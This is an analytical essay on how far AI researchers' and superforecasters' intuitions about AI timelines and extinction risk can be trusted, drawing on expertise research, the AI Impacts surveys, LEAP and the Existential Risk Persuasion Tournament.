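# Can the intuitions of AI researchers and forecasters about AI timelines and risk be trusted?

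## When expert intuition can be trusted, and how AI forecasting measures up

Expert judgment about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly reaches the public as numbers, such as a year by which machines will outdo people at nearly all work or a percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction. These numbers come from surveys of AI researchers, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from forecasting tournaments, and from interviews with researchers. People cite them in arguments about how fast AI should develop and which precautions are worth taking. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of most of these forecasts, because the events they concern may be decades away.

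Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on such forecasts but doesn't need them to be very accurate. It assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including very capable AI before 2030, partly because existing forecasts vary widely. It concludes that developers need safety measures they can apply at any time. That argument would still hold if most of the forecasters turned out to be wrong. But an argument that depends on one particular number, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, requires the people who supplied the number to have some skill at estimating it.

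### Intuition as recognition

In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, where he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and a personal interview. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, which means having more confidence in a judgment than its record of accuracy justifies.

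Gary Klein, another psychologist, started from the opposite experience. He studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at burning buildings. He expected them to choose between two options, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, fixed any flaw they found, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't. This worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their views and found that they agreed on most of what separates the commander from the young Kahneman.

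They take their definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who held that it is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation makes the expert remember information that provides the answer. A chess master can recognize perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific incidents with the nurses, and some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

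Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. Because they treat intuition as recognition, they first require a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable relations between observable cues and later outcomes. Such an environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good bets pay off more often even though any one of them may lose. They also require that the person has had a real opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. If either condition fails, an intuition can be right only by luck.

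Confidence does not make an intuition trustworthy when these conditions are missing. Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the people who have them, and people's confidence depends heavily on whether their evidence is consistent, which redundant and flimsy evidence can easily be. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however poorly grounded it is. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

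Skill also varies across the tasks within a profession. Auditors can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases where professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, without clearly sensing where their skill ends. They think this is the norm. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. They then bring the confidence they earned on short-term judgments to the long-term ones. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, tend to turn down questions outside their competence, perhaps because they learn of their errors quickly and face consequences for them.

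Feedback can also be misleading even when it is fast and plentiful. Robin Hogarth, who studies judgment, calls such settings wicked. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected people and confirmed his hunches. *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth et al., 2015) later treats inference as applying a lesson from one sample to another, which is justified only if both come from the same underlying population. An accurate lesson may therefore also be useless when someone applies it in a different setting from the one where they learned it.

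Where cues are valid but weak, simple formulas tend to do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In one experiment, Lewis Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses, and on new cases the models nearly always did better than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used no information that the clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer to the same case every time. However, a formula needs a measurable outcome, a stock of similar cases, and conditions stable enough to keep it from going out of date. Forecasters can try formulas on some AI questions, but they have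 no stock of cases from which to build one for human extinction.

### Firefighters and political forecasters

A burning building very likely gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and a fire commander with ten years' experience has had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with long-term political forecasting, citing *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on many years of forecasts by specialists in politics and economics. On their reading, highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, because of the environment they were trying to predict: "The task is simply impossible." As an example, they suggest that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

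That reading goes further than Tetlock's data. His main questions had a forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and learning whether it was right) of one to five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out that the book had no results on whether anyone can forecast further ahead. They also had older forecasts, with outcomes known by 2022, that could partly answer that question. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he had also asked which borders would change.

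Specialists clearly beat generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation. The follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and everyone's accuracy fell faster over longer time horizons. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to causal regularity. A country needs a short list of things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

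This evidence is thin. It rests on 15 proliferation specialists across the two years and on three countries that went nuclear, and the specialists on average gave Iran a 52 percent chance of going nuclear, which it did not do. Still, it is enough to reject the idea that a long horizon makes skill impossible. It also complicates the test, because none of these specialists could have practiced on 25-year forecasts and learned from the results. Presumably they understood the causes of proliferation, and the problem was regular enough for that knowledge to help. So an expert can forecast well without a trained intuition for the exact task, but there has to be some other reason to believe the forecast.

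Tetlock's later work found people who are unusually good at forecasting over shorter horizons. According to the Long Now Foundation, they emerged from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. These superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. They come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since they answer many questions and soon see their scores. Whether their skill extends to forecasts as far out as 2100 is unknown. This matters because superforecasters were less worried than specialists about AI's long-run threat in the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

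### Three AI forecasts

The idea of applying these conditions to AI is not new. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with a list of task features that help or hinder experts, drawn partly from Kahneman and Klein. Such predictions did badly on nearly every feature, and worst on feedback, since most AI experts never get any. (The paper is better known for a claim that expert and non-expert predictions look alike. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that claim to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The argument about feedback does not depend on it.)

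Armstrong and Sotala considered dates, and the table adds a nearer and a more distant forecast for comparison. Its verdicts extend Kahneman and Klein's criteria and are not findings from their work.

| Forecast | Cues | Similar past cases | When feedback comes | Can trained intuition develop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a given benchmark next year | Earlier scores, trends in computing power and cost | Many earlier benchmarks | Within a year, as a number | Yes, if the forecaster keeps score |
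| Date of full automation of labor | Benchmark trends, early adoption; their link to the outcome is uncertain | None, only loose analogies | Once, perhaps decades from now | Barely |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Arguments, experiments, incidents; their link to the outcome is disputed | None | In 2100, or never | No |

A benchmark is a standard set of problems on which developers compare AI models. Forecasting benchmark scores meets the conditions for trustworthy intuition, but this means only that skill is possible. A researcher who has never written down a forecast and checked it has had little of the practice those conditions require, even if she has trained many models. The cues that forecasters rely on can also change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems chosen to be very hard for AI, on which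 the best score rose from 2 to 25 percent within months of release. But forecasters who were surprised by that jump learned of their error almost at once and could adjust before their next forecast.

Full automation of labor means that, for every occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Some of the evidence is the same as for benchmarks, so Hogarth's point about samples applies here. Researchers learn how scores respond to more computing power, then apply that lesson to hospitals, building sites and courtrooms, which may not behave like test sets. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of known work will take, but poor at estimating when someone will have a new idea. A forecaster who extrapolates to a date therefore first has to show that only grind remains. If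 the shortest timelines are right, forecasters could get feedback on their dates quite soon, but they would get it only once, too late to train their intuitions.

The feedback problem is worse for forecasts of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies" for the outcomes that matter. They cite earlier evidence that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is delayed, so the delay may make people bolder as well as leave them untrained. As a substitute, they propose reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another such team and learn within days how close they came. This gives people something to practice on, but Karger and his colleagues acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share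 a misconception.

Even if we knew in 2100 whether humanity had survived, we would learn very little about whose forecasts to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores, which square the gap between forecast and outcome, would be 0.01 and 0.0001. Both would look excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Each year without a catastrophe will also feel like confirmation to someone who thinks the risk is negligible, although most years would be just as uneventful if the risk were real but modest. Because this feedback can mislead, the setting looks somewhat wicked.

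Small annual risks are hard to judge by intuition, and they add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is f each year, constant and independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, an annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 7 percent, and an annual risk of 1 percent to about 52 percent. No one has had the experience needed to sense which annual figure is closer to the truth. AI risk surely also changes from year to year, which makes it even harder to judge by intuition.

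If a researcher who trains language models has honestly scored her own benchmark forecasts for several years, her intuition about next year's result deserves some weight. But the risk of human extinction also depends on how governments act, what motivates future AI systems and how resilient societies are, and her record covers none of these. She may know more than most people about how the systems work, which is one part of the problem. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* reports a similar warning from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, that expertise in AI or nuclear engineering does not make someone an expert in reasoning about human extinction. Her answers to both questions may come to mind equally easily, and she has no reliable way of telling by introspection that she has practice in answering only the first.

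### What a failed test shows

A judgment that fails the test may still be true, but we have one less reason to believe it. Kahneman and Klein write that intuitions without skill behind them are "not necessarily wrong", only less trustworthy than intuitions rooted in specific experience. So if a researcher's gut estimate of the risk of extinction is 20 percent, we should give that estimate little weight, but we shouldn't conclude that the risk must be lower.

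The same goes for a researcher whose gut puts it at a hundredth of a percent. He has seen no more extinctions than she has, and a sense that the whole idea is far-fetched is an untrained intuition too. He might reply that he is relying on a base rate, since new technologies have not wiped out humanity so far. That is a better answer, but it is an argument, and it depends on whether AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies, which is most of what the two of them disagree about. One could also say that underestimating extinction is the worse mistake, so high numbers deserve a more lenient hearing. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss a version of this and reject it, I think rightly

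: forecasters should report what they actually believe, and policymakers can then decide how much extra caution a possible catastrophe calls for.

The test also applies only to the part of a forecast that rests on the forecaster's intuition. That part is often large. Armstrong and Sotala observe that even predictions based on measurable things, such as computer speed, need someone to judge why that factor matters and others don't. Anyone who follows the reasoning can check the rest, and the success of the proliferation specialists suggests that it should be checked. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging a non-expert's prediction on its reasoning, with no allowance for a weak premise or a missing step. There is little reason to treat experts' predictions differently where they have had no chance to acquire skill. As a check, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same prediction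 had come from the Archbishop of Canterbury and asking whether it would be any less convincing.

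## The case for AI researchers, and how their answers change with the question

The case for deferring to AI researchers starts with how much more they know about AI than the Archbishop does. They build the systems and have watched the field move. None of them has practiced forecasting human-level AI, but the nuclear proliferation specialists had never practiced making 25-year forecasts either, and they still beat the generalists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes a modest version of this argument, that researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress lets them make educated guesses, even though they are experts in AI research rather than forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors.

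Averaging many researchers' estimates also reduces some of the error. Suppose each researcher's estimate of a date is off by a shared bias b plus an independent personal error with standard deviation s. The average of n estimates then has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. If s is 30 years and n is 1,714, the number of researchers who answered one of the main timeline questions in 2023, personal errors typically shift the average by less than a year. So the average can be far more accurate than nearly all the individual estimates, but only if b is small, because surveying more researchers doesn't reduce b.

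Katja Grace leads the best-known surveys of this kind for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *FAQ*, a defense of the surveys' methodology, Grace (2025) adds that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is relying on some view of the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. The surveys also show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, whether or not they are right to. Grace points out that people have often assumed nobody in the field does.

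### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. In the first two rounds it wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four publication venues and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The 2022 survey got 738 respondents, 17 percent of those contacted, and the 2023 survey got 2,778, or 15 percent. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both sets of results in October 2025.

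With response rates this low, people who fear AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and describing the topic in its 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many of them away. Some researchers did refuse to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

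Grace accepts that such refusals happen but thinks they are few. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote. Their median chance of human extinction or something similar was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the number. It does less to show that the number is accurate, since people who had at most discussed the subject a few times produced it too. They also answered quickly. The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimated 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire and requested "current best guesses".

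AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would allow, the cause is the wording rather than differences between the people. This is called a framing effect, in which wording or format changes people's answers even though the substance of the question stays the same.

AI Impacts calculated the headline year from three points that each respondent supplied, such as a 10 percent chance within five years, a 50 percent chance within 20 and a 90 percent chance within 50. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves' probabilities for every year, and reported the year when the average reached 50 percent. It used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of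 AI timelines?*, found that the fitting had changed one respondent's 90 percent to 99.98 percent. More flexible curves barely changed the overall result, however. Using the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it more, and Adamczewski has very little confidence that either the median or the mean is better.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest framing effect in these surveys is on the predicted date when machines will outdo people at everything. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which applies the same standard to every occupation instead of every task. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility,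 not adoption".

In all three surveys, respondents predicted that FAOL would arrive decades after HLMI. But an occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one large and complicated task, so once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, and certainly not decades later.

| Survey | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL | Gap |
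|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are outdated, and nobody should cite them as researchers' current views. The gap is still instructive, and AI Impacts doesn't know what causes it. The two sets of questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. That instruction can't easily explain such a large gap, since the other respondents would have had to expect a setback that would delay the field by about 70 years. Only the FAOL respondents first gave dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may well make full automation seem further off.

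The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also suggests that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or that they may predict when employers will adopt the machines, despite being told not to. If so, some of the gap comes from how people read the questions rather than from incoherent beliefs. To find out, AI Impacts would have to change one feature of the questions at a time, for example by having people think about the four jobs before they give a date for HLMI.

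Another result fits the earlier date better. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projected each answer forward at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this method assumes that the remaining distance will be like the distance already covered, which is the same problem of grind and insight that Armstrong and Sotala raised.

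Readers of the academic literature mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents saw three probabilities and filled in years, while others saw three years and filled in probabilities. Someone with a settled view should give points on the same curve either way. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers for HLMI in 2023, and they don't lie on a single curve.

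| Format | The respondent's task | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Give the number of years until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed years | Give the chance that HLMI exists within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 30 and 50 percent |

Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 percent likely answered 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put it at only 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. The fitted curves reach 50 percent at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second, and AI Impacts combines the two formats to get its headline dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, found framing effects in all its prediction questions and in pilot studies, and found no clear guidance on which format produces more accurate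 predictions.

Neither format looks neutral. A respondent asked for the year when HLMI reaches a 90 percent chance has to suppose that it will almost certainly arrive eventually. A respondent asked only for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years can give a low number for all three.

### The chance of extinction

Answers about extinction change much less with the wording. In 2023, every respondent estimated the chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all of them also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The first was about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the second was about the chance of this happening within 100 years, and the third was about the chance that human inability to control AI causes it. The median was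 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the other three. On each question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet 51 percent of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for extinction from AI in general, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

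So the 5 percent median doesn't depend on how one question was worded. But getting similar answers to different wordings doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, and it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of their concern, since some wrote about other disasters. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers in a different survey were most worried about AI threatening human existence. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation. AI experts also may not know the arguments about risk well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least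 concerned. This could be because learning the concepts makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

### Odds and percentages

All four extinction questions also required a percentage, and an experiment on the public suggests that this could greatly affect the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the original report on the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists disagreed about AI, also describes a separate survey of college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people examples of low-probability events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then had them fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of 600,000.

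The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Both could work through anchoring, where a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may give a single-digit percentage because small percentages are usually in that range. The lightning example may make the same person's estimate too low. Odds are not a neutral standard either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing risks in the "1 in X" format can mistake a larger X for a larger risk.

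Nobody knew whether AI researchers' answers would change as much, but Grace doubts they would. A researcher whose real guess was one in a million would presumably enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to interpret as an attempt to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, even though they had had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events.

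These are fair points, but they depend on the researcher having a real guess for the format to distort. If he only has a feeling that the risk is small, the format may turn that feeling into 5 percent or one in a million. A direct test would settle more than this argument, but in October 2025 Grace knew of only one observation of the effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says only that its respondents' expertise and quantitative training might make them less susceptible to it.

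### What the gaps prove

If two averages are incompatible, at least one is wrong, and the gap between them sets a minimum on the error without showing which one is wrong. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, at least one of the 2023 averages is 34 years or more from the best estimate. By the same reasoning, at least one of the public's two medians for AI extinction is wrong by a factor of more than 700. A bigger sample wouldn't reduce these errors, because each wording has its own bias b, shared by the people who answer it. Averaging across wordings helps if their biases point in opposite directions, but they may not.

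*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges most of this. It treats the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the aggregate answers, and notes that respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth. It still counts AI researchers among the people best placed to guess. Grace advises treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis of the issues, rather than acting on the exact numbers.

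Adamczewski, whose report AI Impacts published, recommends against quoting a single year. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and reports a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He also wants readers to see the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled forecasts runs from 1 to 60 percent. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date they prefer, but it also hides the difference between the HLMI and FAOL answers.

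### Newer forecasts from LEAP

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as coming soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, provides more recent data. Each month the institute surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, and plans to continue through 2028. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people in the AI industry, so their median is not the view of AI researchers alone. Panelists also explain their reasoning. Because the institute surveys the same people each time, it can track how individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts could not do with a fresh sample for each survey.

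The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, from April and May 2026. The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, a 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

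Panelists also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so neither is the date by which AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050.

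The wording of a LEAP question has also been disputed. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. On average, experts predicted 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Because no scenario described stagnation, panelists might take these achievements as the least they should expect.

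A LEAP author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions allow for much weaker AI. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Another commenter argued that the modest share for "slow" showed that most panelists didn't find it too demanding. But as Yarrow pointed out, you can't detect a framing effect from the answers to one wording. AI Impacts would not have found its 69-year gap if it had asked only about HLMI. The LEAP author said that the panel would include framing tests and that the institute would publish more about them.

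Yarrow also noticed that the institute had reported these predicted shares as the probabilities that experts assigned to each scenario. She compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. If it has, nearly all of them will say so. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might therefore answer 100 percent, the most likely share, or 51 percent, the average over both possibilities. Only the second answer matches the probability of an eruption, and only because volcanologists would agree on what happened. A panel judging AI progress may not agree. One of LEAP's own forecasters admitted misreading the question. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now gives the figures as shares of the panel. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the problem by asking panelists for the probability that a majority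 would agree.

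## The case for superforecasters, and why neither side persuaded the other

Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's superforecasters and experts differ by only three years on when. Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) disagreed far more about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After months of argument, with money offered for persuading people, the median expert put the probability at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. How much weight the lower estimate deserves depends on how much a superforecaster's track record should count as evidence on this question.

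### What the record covers

Superforecasters earned their name in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these as a way to find out who gives the most accurate probabilities, and on which topics. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that some people are consistently more accurate than others, which is hard to explain by luck. AI researchers who answer surveys have no comparable record.

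*Who Predicted 2022*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives some idea of the size of superforecasters' advantage. It reports the results of a smaller contest in which 508 people forecast the events of one year. The median superforecaster beat 84 percent of the other entrants, and the combined forecast of the 12 superforecasters scored at the 97th percentile. But the simple average of all 508 entrants' forecasts did as well as the median superforecaster, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, reached the 99.5th percentile.

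There are reasons to expect superforecasters' skill to carry over to AI. They have practiced estimating probabilities for unfamiliar questions and have seen how they scored. They also tend to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), which gives them some protection against the coherent but poorly grounded stories Kahneman warned about. And because they are generalists, their careers usually don't depend on AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's later work on this disagreement argued that AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. That seems broadly fair, although someone with a reputation for sober forecasts may also hesitate to announce an alarming one.

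The main weakness of the case is that superforecasters built their record on short-term questions. In a six-year online competition that compared them with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days, while XPT questions concerned dates up to 78 years away. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, adds that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to events unlike anything in the past.

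Not all forecasters with good records give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that did very well in Alexander's contests, gives higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cautioned that the two groups answered different questions, but thought the gap was too large for that to explain fully.

### How the tournament worked

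According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses those two figures but also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the reversal must be a slip.) The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk in general.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, explained them in writing, and revised both in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, paying them for correctly predicting what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This skill is called intersubjective accuracy.

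A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
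|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These medians look more exact than they are. For extinction from all causes, the top of the 95 percent confidence interval around the superforecasters' median was only about twice the bottom. But that interval describes how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, and it would be just as narrow if they all shared the same mistake. Karger, who helped run the tournament, says nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events from people (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants also answered in percentages, the format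 that produced such high numbers from the public.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for the same people without that assumption. The AI experts' median went from 2 to 6 percent. So the experts were about nine times as worried before they all assumed AGI, and still six times as worried afterwards. (Only about 20 experts answered, and the follow-up defined extinction less carefully.)

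The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38 percent, but that was still higher than their estimate of 0.074 percent for nuclear war.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, including those who argued most. In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely about distant dates, where feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme answers to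 long-range questions but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people would be about AI in the long run.

Confident skeptics are just as safe from embarrassment, since someone who wrongly puts extinction by 2100 at one in a million will probably never have to explain himself. His forecast is also extreme, though it doesn't look that way on a percentage scale. One in a million is less than half a percentage point below the superforecasters' median, but it is lower by a factor of 3,800. A forecast of 30 percent is higher than their median by a factor of only about 80. So both sides may have kept their views because they looked for confirming evidence, and this explanation gives no reason to think that only the worried side did so.

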